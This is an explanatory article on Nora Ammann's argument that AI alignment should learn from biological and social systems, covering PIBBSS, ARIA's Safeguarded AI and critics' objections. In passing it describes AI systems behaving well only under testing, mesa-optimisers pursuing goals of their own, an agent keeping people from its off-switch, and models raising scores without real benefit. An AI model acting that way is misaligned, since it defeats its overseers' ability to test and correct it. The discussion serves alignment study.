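# Nora Ammann's case for interdisciplinary AI alignment research

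## Ammann and the problem of studying AI systems that do not yet exist

Nora Ammann is an artificial intelligence (AI) safety researcher who argues that people trying to make advanced AI safe should learn from intelligent behaviour wherever it already occurs, in organisms, brains, markets and societies as well as in computers. In 2021 Ammann co-founded a research initiative to act on that idea, Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), now called Principles of Intelligence.

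Ammann's argument concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue aims that people endorse. A system might have the wrong aim, as it would if a video site trained its recommendation system to maximise viewing time when its users wanted something worth watching. Another system might behave well while its developers test it, then act differently in circumstances the tests didn't cover. Ammann therefore asks both which objectives people should direct AI towards and how they can do so robustly.

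### Career

Ammann's background is in complex systems studies, philosophy of science and political philosophy, according to *Nora Ammann*, a Foresight Institute biography from the PIBBSS years. Complex systems research uses shared mathematical methods to study systems, such as flocks and economies, whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that no part shows alone. Philosophy of science examines how a science comes to know what it knows. Ammann combines the two in writing on alignment, asking the philosophical question of how anyone could come to know things about future AI and looking for part of the answer in complex systems. Ammann was also a research manager at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an affiliate of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in Prague, according to *Nora Ammann*, a profile from MATS, a training programme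 for alignment researchers.

Ammann led PIBBSS until the middle of 2024. On 1 July, Ammann announced in *New Executive Team & Board* (2024) a move to Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), as technical specialist under programme director David Dalrymple. Lucas Teixeira and Dušan Nešić took over at PIBBSS, and Ammann joined its new board.

Dalrymple has since handed the whole programme to Ammann, as ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reported on 30 April. Ammann signed the second version of the programme's thesis, its founding statement of aims, as programme director in May 2026, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still carried the announcement of the appointment in late November. The programme has £59 million to build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove mathematically that it meets its specification.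 These methods come from mathematics and computer science, so the programme's success or failure will be weak evidence about the interdisciplinary case Ammann made at PIBBSS. Ammann stayed interested in social systems and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), on how people could lose influence over their societies through many small steps in AI development.

### Epistemic access

Ammann's case starts from a problem she described in August 2022, in one of a loose collection of posts called *Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment*. Alignment is mainly a concern about systems more capable than any that exist, so researchers cannot examine them yet. Ammann calls this the problem of epistemic access ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge).

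Ammann contrasts alignment research with curing a disease, raising the yield of a crop and putting up a taller building. A medical researcher observes patients, forms an idea of what is wrong, tries a drug, sees how it fails and tries a better one. The researcher can observe the disease both to form ideas and to check whether each attempted cure works. An alignment researcher thinking about a future system cannot observe that system for either purpose.

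AI systems that do not yet exist have left no traces to study, unlike many other things that researchers cannot observe directly. Astronomers infer black holes from gravitational waves and the light of matter falling into them, and historians reconstruct ancient Rome from texts and ruins. Researchers interested in future AI systems have to study stand-ins, such as present-day AI models, mathematical abstractions or animals. However rigorous this work is, experiments on a stand-in alone cannot show whether the findings apply to the future system.

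Trial and error also requires that people can recover from the errors. An engineer whose prototype bridge collapses can build another. But if a highly capable AI system could do irreversible damage, the first serious failure might leave no chance of a second attempt. Developers would then need some grounds for confidence in the system before running the test that would ordinarily provide them.

Ammann claims only that the standard methods of science and engineering are less effective for alignment than for most problems, not that they are useless. How much less effective they are changes as AI improves. Researchers can now directly test some behaviour that was hypothetical in 2022, which has led critics to ask whether detours through biology or economics are still necessary.

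Ammann's current programme, ARIA's Safeguarded AI, has run into this difficulty. ARIA planned it partly on the hypothesis that developers might not make the riskiest AI openly available. The planners were well-funded specialists looking only a few years ahead, but within three years AI progress had exceeded their projections and, by ARIA's own account, falsified that hypothesis. The agency dropped its plan to invest in specialised AI systems that would use the programme's tools. It instead invested more in the tools themselves and shifted their application towards cybersecurity.

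### Charting the space of intelligent behaviour

Ammann begins responding to this problem by picturing a space, of uncertain size, that contains every possible form of intelligent behaviour. A crow solving a puzzle, a stock market and a chess program each occupy a different spot in it. Advanced AI will occupy regions that nobody has visited. Research strategies are ways of charting the space, and alignment as a whole is, roughly, learning to move through it safely.

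The picture is a metaphor with no measure of distance, so it cannot show how far a crow or a chatbot is from future AI. It is still useful for classifying alignment research, which Ammann sorts by the kind of system researchers build theories about and by where they look for evidence that the theories are right. This gives three strategies: tinkering, idealisation and intelligence-in-the-wild.

**Tinkering** is experimental work on current machine-learning systems. Researchers observe how these systems behave, find out how they fail to be safe, and try to fix them. Ammann places this work at the edge of what engineers already know how to build, and it includes most of what people call AI safety research. It provides plenty of direct evidence, but it relies on the assumption that advanced AI will resemble current systems closely enough for at least some of the lessons to carry over.

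One of Ammann's examples is iterated distillation and amplification, a training scheme that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed. A person works with several copies of an AI model to answer questions too hard for the person or the model alone. Developers then train a new model to give such answers directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new model. Developers hope the models will become more capable while human judgement remains part of the process. Experimenters can test whether a few cycles work on the models they have. They most want to know whether the scheme would still work after many more cycles, on a model far more capable than its supervisor, but their experiments can't test that.

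**Idealisation** starts with theories of perfect reasoning. Researchers take a framework such as decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, and work out how an agent that followed it without error would behave and what would make such an agent safe. In the standard version, the agent scores each action *a* by its expected utility, the sum over all possible outcomes *o* of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(*o*) is the value the agent places on the outcome. The agent then takes the action with the highest score.

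Suppose that U measures only how much of some task gets done. Switching the agent off would end the task, so, other things being equal, actions that keep people away from the switch score higher than actions that let them reach it. Researchers can work this out without building anything, and the conclusion holds for every machine that fits the description, whether or not it looks like present-day AI. But no physical machine fits the description exactly, because it has limited time and memory and is never an ideal reasoner. Researchers have few ways of checking by observation how much these differences matter. Ammann sees reasons to think idealised theories are more relevant to advanced AI than experiments on current models, and reasons to think they are less relevant, and does not choose between the two views.

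**Intelligence-in-the-wild** is Ammann's name for learning about AI from natural and social systems that already behave intelligently. It draws on observations and experiments from biology, neuroscience, economics and similar fields, some of which have been collecting such evidence for more than a century. The strategy depends on what Ammann calls realism about intelligence, the view that intelligent behaviour is more than a theoretical construct and can be studied like any other phenomenon in the world.

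Ammann's clearest example comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. That goal may differ from the one its developers trained it on. They used human evolution as a model. Natural selection, a search process that favours whatever spreads genes, produced humans, who also search for ways to get what they want and who want many things besides spreading their genes. Contraception is the usual illustration. AI training is also a search process, so it might likewise produce a system with goals of its own.

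The comparison provides a real case in which a search process produced a searcher with different goals, which neither the AI models of the time nor an abstract theory could provide. But natural selection differs in many ways from the training of a neural network, and researchers cannot tell from the human case alone how often, or under what conditions, the same split would occur in AI. They have to establish that the two processes are alike in the respects that matter, which takes detailed knowledge of both.

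Ammann acknowledges that the strategies overlap. Iterated distillation and amplification, which Ammann only tentatively classifies as tinkering, contains a good deal of idealised reasoning about what would happen if the cycle continued.

### The case for diversifying

Ammann argues that intelligence-in-the-wild is rarer in alignment research than tinkering or idealisation, and that the field would benefit from more of it, though not as a replacement for the other approaches. Ammann calls it an epistemic bet, a research strategy that people adopt on the informed but uncertain expectation that it will yield knowledge. Because nobody can be sure that an approach will work before trying it, Ammann suggests spreading research over several approaches for the same reasons that an investor spreads money over several assets.

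The comparison with investment works only if the research strategies do not all fail together, because diversification protects investors only when their assets do not all fall together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three strategies has a one-in-five chance of producing what alignment needs. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If they all depend on the same assumption, and so succeed or fail together, it stays at 20%.

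Ammann's classification helps the argument here because the three strategies have different weak points. Tinkering fails if advanced AI turns out very unlike current models, idealisation if real systems never come near the ideal, and intelligence-in-the-wild if what holds for brains and markets does not hold for machines. Some unforeseen kind of AI could defeat all three, but they rest on largely different assumptions. Research also differs from investment in a way that favours Ammann's case. An investor receives the average of a portfolio's returns, whereas a field can benefit from its best result even when other projects fail.

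The argument cannot show that this particular bet is a good one. People and money are limited, and each researcher who moves to a neglected approach leaves another. The move is worthwhile if an extra researcher would add little to the crowded approaches and the neglected one has a real chance of working. Researchers may have neglected an approach because they overlooked it, or because they examined it and found it unpromising. Ammann does not estimate the chance of success or say what share of the field's effort the strategy deserves. The case therefore needs a positive reason to expect lessons from natural systems. Ammann's reason is the idea that intelligent behaviour follows shared principles in very different systems.

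### The founding of PIBBSS

PIBBSS put the bet into practice. In *PIBBSS*, a short entry from August 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, Ammann wrote that its purpose was to transfer knowledge to alignment from fields that study intelligent behaviour in natural systems. The purpose changed little in the next two years. *Apply to the PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship*, the call for 2024 fellows, still described the initiative as making "a specific epistemic bet".

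The organisers thought the obstacle was practical. A useful comparison between, say, an ecosystem and an AI system requires someone who understands both. Few alignment researchers have time to master ecology, and most ecologists have never heard of alignment and would not advance their careers by working on it. PIBBSS therefore ran a summer fellowship that paired alignment researchers with people from other fields. The alignment researchers proposed projects and mentored the fellows, who had graduate-level research experience and knowledge of the other field. The organisers expected many projects to fail but reckoned that a few successful ones would make up for the rest.

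The first call for fellows, *Announcing the PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship* (2022), invited researchers from fields as varied as ecology, neuroscience, linguistics, legal theory and statistical mechanics. The organisers included statistical mechanics, the physics of how large-scale properties such as temperature arise from huge numbers of particles, because they were interested in complex systems generally, not only biological and social ones. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker concerned with risks to humanity's future, funded the programme. Its partners were Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study and two groups that work on such risks, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and a Swiss counterpart.

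One of that summer's sample projects illustrates what the organisers wanted. Energy-rich ecosystems, such as tropical rainforests, hold a great many species, many of which feed in relatively simple ways. Where energy is scarce there are fewer species, and several of them show a more general intelligence in finding food. Alignment researchers were then debating whether advanced AI would take the form of single, general agents or many specialised services. The project would examine whether ecologists' models of energy and specialisation could indicate how the supply of computing power and the potential profits would push AI towards one form or the other. A fellow would first have to check whether the ecological pattern held in deserts, mountains and seas before asking whether it also applied to AI.

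## The argument that natural systems can teach us about artificial ones

Ammann set out the reason to expect such lessons in a post of 21 October 2022 about intelligent behaviour across systems, scales and substrates. A substrate is the material a system works in, such as neurons or silicon. The argument has three premises:

1. Intelligent behaviour is a real phenomenon in nature, not just a product of theory or language.
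2. Some of the principles behind it hold across different materials and scales.
3. Existing natural and social systems behave intelligently, so researchers can study those principles by observation and experiment.

Ammann concludes that studying natural and social systems can help people understand AI systems and design them to have the properties they want.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is true but useless if read weakly. For example, every intelligent system uses energy, but nobody can infer from this whether an AI system will pursue its developers' aims. The conclusion needs a stronger version of the premise, in which some of the shared principles matter for safety and the principles apply to future AI. Ammann does not prove either point, and treats how widely the principles apply as the central research question, which makes premise 2 a hypothesis to test.

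### Why partial resemblance is enough

Ammann expects intelligent behaviour to be only "mostly" independent of substrate, but thinks that is enough for natural systems to teach us about artificial ones. Similarly, researchers who test a drug on mice need the mice to resemble people only in whatever the drug acts on.

Ammann borrows a distinction between paradigm and marginal cases of Darwinian evolution from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. Bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic are a paradigm case, while firms that copy one another's methods and change them in the process are a more marginal one. A theory can describe the paradigm cases precisely and then explain how the marginal ones differ. Ammann wants to treat intelligence the same way, using many natural systems to learn which principles are typical and which depend on how a particular system is built.

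The distinction is harder to use for intelligence than for evolution. Biologists can use a well-tested theory of natural selection to decide what makes a case typical, but nobody has an equally accepted theory of intelligence. If researchers choose animals as the paradigm, they make AI a marginal case by definition and learn nothing about it.

### Three uses of analogy

Ammann's post illustrates cross-system reasoning with a table of how different systems learn. It describes evolution in terms of Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian populations" and science in terms of the philosopher Karl Popper's account of it. Ammann offers the table as an illustration and does not insist that its analogies are valid. Textbook descriptions of four systems give a comparison of the same kind:

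| System | What changes | What corrects it | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological evolution | Inherited traits | Survival and reproduction | Genes of the organisms that reproduce most |
| Science, on Popper's account | Theories | Attempts to refute them | Theories that survive the attempts |
| A market | Firms' products and methods | Profit and loss | Methods of the firms that stay in business |
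| Machine learning | A model's internal settings | A score on training tasks | Settings that improve the score |

Other researchers have drawn similar comparisons. *The roots of rationality* identifies six processes that make behaviour adaptive: thinking, learning and development in individuals, and market selection, cultural evolution and genetic evolution in populations.

Ammann sees three uses for such analogies. They can suggest new questions, such as whether science as a whole pursues a goal. They can also let researchers exploit what Ammann calls a knowledge gradient, using a system they understand well to work out what to look for in one they understand badly. For example, what biologists know about how genes evolve might help people who study how cultures evolve. Finally, analogies can give designers ideas to copy and failures to expect.

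A failed analogy can be useful too, because where it breaks down shows which differences matter. In the table, machine learning fits less well than it first appears to. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, whereas the usual training methods calculate which way to adjust each setting. Lessons from evolution that depend on blind variation may therefore not apply to machine learning.

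If researchers count both matches and mismatches between natural and artificial systems as progress, no result can count against the strategy. They can avoid this problem by writing down in advance where they expect an analogy to hold. Ammann similarly cautions that an interesting analogy is only the start of an investigation, and that experiments or mathematics must eventually back it up.

### Herbert Simon's test

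Ammann takes a test for usable analogies from *The Sciences of the Artificial* by Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research. Simon distinguishes the inner workings of a designed object from the environment in which it has to succeed. Objects with very different inner workings can do the same job. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time, although they share almost no parts. Such systems are functionally equivalent, meaning that they behave alike towards their surroundings.

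Ammann reads Simon as saying that an analogy between systems is usable to the extent that the systems are functionally equivalent and researchers can predict the behaviour they care about without the details of how each one works. Simon thought this kind of abstraction was easiest when behaviour comes from how the parts fit together and depends on only a few properties of the parts themselves.

Simon uses the example of the electricity in his house, some of which came from an early atomic power station at Shippingport. Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, apply equally to power from an atomic plant, a coal plant or a windmill, so the atomic power did not "simulate" the other kinds. A person designing a kettle can ignore where the current comes from.

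Ammann claims that intelligent behaviour is a robust abstraction, as electricity is. This is the boldest claim in the post, and it has much less support than the electricity example. Maxwell's equations give exact predictions, and nobody has anything comparable for intelligence. Even with electricity, the details that people can ignore depend on their question. For example, an engineer who must keep the lights on during a windless evening can't ignore the difference between a windmill and a coal plant.

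Simon could also rely on equations that physicists had already tested. Alignment researchers have to judge an analogy before they know the answer, so they face the problem of epistemic access again. Two systems are functionally equivalent if they behave alike in the relevant circumstances, but for advanced AI those include many that nobody has observed.

Researchers can still apply part of the test. Some conclusions rest on a feature that future systems will probably have, such as training against an imperfect score, and researchers can reach these without knowing everything else about the system. They can also vary the parts of current systems and see whether the behaviour persists.

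Ammann suggests a further check in *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. People should distrust any single analogy, but can be more confident about a point on which several converge. This works only if the analogies are independent. Evolution, markets and machine learning may look alike partly because people describe all three in the language of selection. Simon's test can therefore rule out bad analogies early and show what to check in the others, but it cannot guarantee that a promising one will hold for future AI.

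### Evolution

Hubinger and colleagues developed the idea of the mesa-optimiser from a comparison between human evolution and AI training, and that comparison passes part of the test. In both cases, an outer process changes an inner system based on the system's results, without directly inspecting its goals. This description leaves out nearly all the detail but still explains how the inner system could end up with a goal different from what the outer process selects for.

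The missing detail matters more for how often that would happen. Natural selection acts on a genome, which helps build a brain that then learns for itself, while training usually adjusts an AI model's settings directly. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* accepts that evolution and some AI training share a two-layer structure. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI as broadly capable as a person.) It disputes the further assumption that an outer search process will produce the whole of an AGI's inner algorithm, as evolution produced the human brain. If developers wrote much of that algorithm themselves, the comparison would be much weaker.

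One sample project for PIBBSS's first fellowship, which the organisers announced in December 2021, drew on evolutionary biology to study why organisms keep working despite mutations and changes in their surroundings. Robust designs might be so common that a random search tends to find them, or natural selection might favour robustness because mutations and shocks keep testing it. The same question arises in AI training. If robustly well-behaved models are common among the possible ones, ordinary training may find them, but if they are rare, developers will have to aim for robustness deliberately.

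Biologists and philosophers have also argued for decades about what counts as an agent, a word that alignment researchers use constantly. In *Concepts of agency in biology* (2023), Ammann summarised a paper by the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha, who distinguishes four meanings:

- A minimal agent does things, as well as having things happen to it. A rat that reaches for a lever is doing something, but a rat whose paw a scientist moves is not.
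- An intelligent agent, in the sense AI researchers use, senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. Thermostats and bacteria both qualify.
- A rational agent, in the economist's sense, chooses consistently enough to behave as if it were maximising some quantity. Researchers have checked the choices of rats, pigeons and insects for this consistency.
- An intentional agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions.

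An argument can be sound for one meaning of "agent" and fail for another. A machine that weighs the distant consequences of its actions may have a reason to stop people switching it off, but a thermostat, which is an intelligent agent on Okasha's list, has no such reason. Many alignment researchers worry about the pursuit of long-range consequences. Ammann points out that none of the four meanings clearly captures this idea, and is unsure whether it is coherent.

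Okasha also separates the claim that organisms really are agents from the practice of treating them as agents to help explain their behaviour. A strong version of the claim holds that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. *Biological agency* argues that this version is theoretically unsound and has no support in current biology. This criticism does not apply to treating organisms as if they were agents, because the practice makes no claim about what they really are. Alignment researchers can borrow the practice without settling the dispute.

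### Biology and neuroscience

Ammann's main example of this strategy is the research of Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies problem-solving in cells and tissues as well as in brains. Following the psychologist William James, Levin defines intelligence as "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it".

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) gives an example from newts. Eight to ten cells normally form the wall of a newt's kidney tubule. When experimenters gave newts extra copies of their genome, the cells grew larger and fewer of them formed the same tube. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around itself, leaving a hollow in the middle. The newts formed the same structure by a different mechanism, which is Simon's functional equivalence within one species. The result makes premise 2 more plausible, but every version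 of the tubule was made from newt cells, so the experiment cannot show that the principle extends to machines.

In another experiment, researchers exposed planarians, a kind of flatworm, to barium, which interferes with the electrical activity of cells. The worms' heads quickly disintegrated. They then grew new heads that worked despite the barium, using a handful of genes out of tens of thousands to cope with a problem their ancestors had not faced.

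In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin try to measure such abilities on a scale that could apply to any system. They define search efficiency as K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent), where τ_blind is how much of a resource, such as energy, a random search uses on average to reach the goal, and τ_agent is how much the organism uses. If random search would use 1,000 units of energy and the organism uses 10, K is 2. They model these worms and an amoeba following a chemical trail, and estimate that such organisms are between two hundred and a sextillion (10²¹) times as efficient as random search, or a K of about 2.3 to 21.

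The larger number is less impressive than it sounds. There are about 27 billion billion ways to choose five genes from 20,000, so even a crude method of narrowing the choice will beat random search by an enormous factor. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as the random search it uses for comparison. Its use for alignment is further limited because it measures how efficiently a system reaches its goal, and alignment also depends on which goal the system has.

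Some philosophers and biologists think that this research uses words such as "learning" and "memory" so loosely that they become metaphors. One review found that experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms do not always replicate. The philosopher Carrie Figdor raises a more serious problem for Ammann. She argues that cognitive functions evolve together with the particular organs that perform them, so researchers cannot freely assign them to unrelated species. If she is right, assigning them to machines is even harder to justify. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that the wider use of such terms should be judged by the discoveries it leads to. That is a reasonable standard, but discoveries in regenerative biology would not justify using the terms for AI.

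Pezzulo and Levin propose, as lessons for AI, that engineers build machines from parts that are themselves capable, assemble and rebuild themselves, use physical constraints and constantly signal to one another. Levin's laboratory has research funding from a company interested in biologically inspired AI. The proposals are mainly about making machines more capable and resilient. That is valuable if a machine has the right goal, but it could work against safety, because a machine that reaches its goal whatever anyone does to its parts is very hard to correct if the goal is wrong.

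Neuroscience may offer a closer comparison. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes studies the brain partly because the first AGI might work like one, which would make the analogy nearly literal. Another analogy from neuroscience may be misleading. Psychologists and neuroscientists often model people and animals as reinforcement learners, which repeat what earns a reward, and this can make AI systems trained by reward seem basically the same kind of thing. Another sample project for PIBBSS's first fellowship started from preliminary evidence that this model of people has limits when they learn from someone else's approval or criticism, which is the kind of feedback developers rely on when they train AI on human judgements.

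### Philosophy of science

Philosophy of science provides ways to check these comparisons. *"Dirty concepts" in AI alignment discourses* (2023) draws on a talk at PIBBSS by the philosopher Javier Gomez-Lavin. Gomez-Lavin argues that cognitive scientists often slip philosophical assumptions into technical terms. For example, they may introduce working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly, as though it involved the will, and then measure something much narrower in the experiment. If working memory includes the will, it covers most of thought and no longer explains any particular part of it.

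Gomez-Lavin proposes collecting and tracking the definitions that researchers use in their experiments, without forcing everyone to adopt one. The post recommends the same for "agency", "values", "planning" and "deception" in alignment. The problem affects analogies because a shared word can make two systems look more alike than they are. "Learning", the subject of Ammann's table, is an obvious candidate for this confusion.

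Ammann also used philosophy of science to ask what alignment research should produce. In August 2022 Ammann named four "epistemic artefacts", or kinds of insight: clearer concepts, accounts of how AI could cause harm, descriptions of the behaviour people want from AI, and full proposals for achieving it. Most of the work on evolution and biology above contributes to the first two. Clearer concepts can improve a proposal or reveal a flaw in one, but researchers need a further argument to turn a fact about worms or newts into a method for training AI.

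### Economics and the firms without customers

Economists already have theories in which markets learn. *Is the market really a good teacher?* (Seppecher, Salle and Lang, 2019), for example, models market mechanisms as collective learning by firms in a simulated economy. Ammann uses markets to think about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it.

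Firms pursue profit, which is at best a rough measure of the good their products do, so markets ought to be badly exposed to Goodhart's law. Yet they supply a great deal that people really want. Ammann asks why markets do not succumb to the law entirely. She accepts that they do in part, and mentions marketing as a possible example.

To show what complete failure would look like, Ammann adapts a scenario from the writer Scott Alexander in which AI runs two firms. Firm A makes mining machines out of iron and sells them to firm B, which uses them to mine iron and sells it to firm A. Neither has any other customer.

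Suppose B starts with 100 machines, which cost £12,000 each. Each machine mines 15 tonnes of iron in a year and then wears out. B sells the iron to A for £1,000 a tonne, and A makes a new machine from every 10 tonnes. There are no other costs, and A lends B whatever B needs to buy the next year's machines. In the first year, B spends £1.2 million on machines and sells £1.5 million of iron. A turns that iron into 150 machines and sells them for £1.8 million, so each firm makes a profit of £300,000.

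| Year | Machines at work | Iron mined | Combined profit | Iron in goods that people use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,500 tonnes | £600,000 | None |
| 2 | 150 | 2,250 tonnes | £900,000 | None |
| 3 | 225 | 3,375 tonnes | £1,350,000 | None |

Profits grow by half every year, reaching almost £35 million by the eleventh. The firms do very well by the measure they optimise, but no person has gained anything from this. Ammann calls this a "value grounding problem" because the measure has lost its connection to human welfare.

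Suppose instead that B sells 500 of its 1,500 tonnes to a bicycle-maker, and A uses the other 1,000 to replace B's worn-out machines. If people dislike the bicycles and stop buying them, B loses £500,000 of sales. Its revenue falls to £1 million while its machines cost £1.2 million, so its £300,000 profit becomes a £200,000 loss. B's profit therefore depends on what cyclists want, even though B never deals with them. But profit tracks what people want only while firms have no easier way to earn it. If A offers to buy the extra 500 tonnes to make more machines, B can ignore the cyclists and still make money.

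Ammann wonders whether markets' partial resistance to Goodhart's law could help people make machine-learning systems more robust. Applying Simon's test leads to one conclusion about the warning and another about the remedy.

The warning applies fairly well to AI. A market and a training process both adjust a system to raise a score that stands in for something people value. Researchers can recognize the danger by checking whether the system can raise its score without benefiting anyone, regardless of whether it consists of firms or artificial neurons. Two AI models that learned only from each other's scores would be in much the same position as the mining firms, because their scores could rise indefinitely while their answers became useless to people.

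The remedy transfers less well, because it depends on parts of a market that ordinary training lacks. Customers spend their own money, judge products by using them and can switch to a competitor. A model in training is usually scored by a system its developers chose, and it cannot lose customers to a rival. Developers would have to build substitutes, such as having several independent groups of people judge a model's work after using it. Ammann also suggests looking at how governments correct market failures such as monopoly, which might translate into a rule against letting one scoring system alone decide a model's training.

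Researchers can test these ideas on current models by training some against one fixed score and others against several independent scores, then asking people who weren't involved in the training which models help them more. If the models trained against several scores did no better, the analogy would have failed on a point its supporters had named in advance.

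## Objections from other researchers and Ammann's replies

Ammann's two 2022 posts on this argument drew almost no response on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. By 30 May 2026, the post on the space of intelligent behaviour had 18 points (the sum of readers' votes, with more weight for established members), the one on systems, scales and substrates had 12, and neither had any comments. Two later pieces started a debate. Ammann's December 2023 dialogue with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had 65 points and 11 comments by 23 March 2026. A September 2024 post in which Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, explained a donation to PIBBSS had 116 points and 21 comments by 30 May 2026.

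The low counts show that few readers engaged with the 2022 argument, but they don't show why. Later critics mostly discussed complex systems research as a field and PIBBSS as an organisation, so readers have to work out which of Ammann's premises each objection casts doubt on.

### Habryka's objections to complex systems research

Habryka opened the dialogue *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)* (Ammann, 2023) by calling complex-systems thinking "usually a trap". He had spent several long periods studying work from the Santa Fe Institute, the field's best-known research centre, and eventually decided that the researchers weren't really saying anything.

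Ammann conceded much of this. She agreed that some work under the label is bad or hollow, including one of the papers Habryka cited, which in her view applied a clever method to an arbitrary subject with no larger question behind it. She defended only the better examples of complex systems research, not the whole field. She values these partly for their attention to how agents and their surroundings affect each other. A researcher who compares agents in a fixed environment will find that differences inside the agents explain everything, because nothing else varied. Alignment researchers risk the same mistake if they test a model in one kind of setting and credit its good behaviour entirely to the model.

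Given this concession, Ammann needs a way to tell good work from hollow work. A commenter on the dialogue suggested trying several methods on a single problem in the same computer simulation, and deciding beforehand what would count as a better answer.

Habryka next objected that groups of researchers need a shared language and shared ways of settling disputes to make progress, such as experiments for questions of fact and proofs for questions of logic. Much interdisciplinary work, he argued, starts with neither. Ammann replied that the better complex systems research does have shared methods, which came from physics, network science and the mathematics of systems that change over time. Its founders defined the field by those methods rather than by a subject such as chemistry or economics. Habryka liked the idea but still could not tell what the methods were.

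The commenters also disagreed about how to define the field. One described it as physicists' ways of thinking applied to things with many interacting parts, and noted that most of its leading figures trained as physicists. On this view, its core is widely useful mathematics, including the theory of networks and of phase transitions (sudden changes like water freezing). Another had given up on a textbook whose definition seemed to fit any changing system, and preferred the account of David Krakauer, the Santa Fe Institute's president, who says that complex systems carry an internal encoding of the world they live in. By his account, a microbe's genome and a brain both do this, but a hurricane does not, however intricate it is. Habryka observed that this hardly sounds like physics applied to new topics.

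The dispute matters to Ammann's case because each definition answers a different objection, and neither provides both the shared methods and the grouping of systems that the case needs. The physicists' definition supplies the shared methods Habryka asked for, but those methods work on power grids as well as on brains, so they give no special reason to expect lessons about intelligence. Krakauer's definition groups brains, markets and AI together, as Ammann's second premise requires, but Krakauer deliberately does not insist on particular methods for studying them.

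Habryka also thought that people overvalue expertise. In his view, how much someone contributes to a problem depends mostly on how capable and knowledgeable they are in general. As evidence, he said it is "not that rare" for a researcher to win Nobel prizes in two fields, but it is extremely rare. A commenter counted two such people among 739 science awards up to 2023, but there was only one, Marie Curie, who won in physics and chemistry. Linus Pauling won in chemistry and peace, while John Bardeen, Frederick Sanger and Barry Sharpless each won two science prizes in the same field.

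Four people are too few to prove much, and the wider point could be right without the example. PIBBSS does take general ability into account. Dušan Nešić described a selection process that starts with CVs and letters, moves on to trial research tasks, and ends with interviews and matching with mentors. As applications grew, the organisers raised the standard so that about the same number of people passed the first stage.

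Finally, Habryka felt that PIBBSS values intellectual diversity more than he would. He could accept Ammann's case for diversifying research strategies while doubting that this requires people from different fields. If that doubt is correct, an able generalist who spends a summer learning ecology should do about as well as an ecologist who spends it learning about alignment. PIBBSS's record cannot settle the question, because the fellowship has no such generalists to compare its fellows with.

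### Kidd's reasons for giving $25,000

Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund, an online funding platform, and described PIBBSS as a home for "blue sky" research, meaning basic research with an uncertain payoff and no near-term use. This support is more significant because Kidd's own programme, MATS, is the obvious alternative to PIBBSS for someone entering the field.

Kidd thought much of this basic research would probably come to nothing, but that it could be critical if alignment turns out to be harder than expected. That might happen if early AI systems can't help with alignment research, or if AI starts improving itself very quickly. Basic research would also be worth more if advanced AI took longer to arrive than Kidd expected. Kidd still considered MATS's mixture of basic and applied work the better strategy overall. But MATS and the AI companies were already doing that work, and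 large funders were moving towards applied research, so PIBBSS was filling a gap. Ammann's case relies on the same reasoning about neglected approaches.

Kidd's second reason was about developing and recruiting researchers. MATS calls one type of researcher "connectors". They link exploratory theory to experiments and sometimes start a new line of research, and Kidd thought they need 12 to 24 months to develop. MATS lasts ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and picks participants to suit its mentors' existing projects. Kidd also thought PIBBSS had a decent record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science and helping them use their skills in new ways.

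The donation is weaker evidence about the research itself. Kidd admitted not knowing how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to defer to experts. Kidd also had not examined how PIBBSS chose its fellows. Kidd gave the minimum the project had asked for and expected it to make little difference to an organisation with a large budget.

One commenter doubted that developers would use such research even if it succeeded. The commenter was discussing agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what agents are and how they reason, but the doubt applies to any slow, basic research. The commenter argued that developers will have methods that are many times easier and will probably be enough if AI improves gradually. If progress is sudden, the commenter expected everyone to die whatever theorists had discovered.

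Kidd replied that deep theory could still matter if AI development stalled for a long time, or if people had to oversee alignment research done by AI. The commenter would respond to the first case by waiting until the extra time arrived. That would save effort now, but by Kidd's estimate it takes a year or two to train the people who would use the time. The commenter found the second case the most persuasive argument for agent foundations, but doubted that human experts could follow the AI's ideas for long.

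The second case has since become much less hypothetical. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained other models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, improving the scores on all ten without making the models less capable. People now have to judge whether fixes like these correct the underlying failures or only improve the scores, and a better theory of these systems would help.

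### The worry about mainstream interpretability

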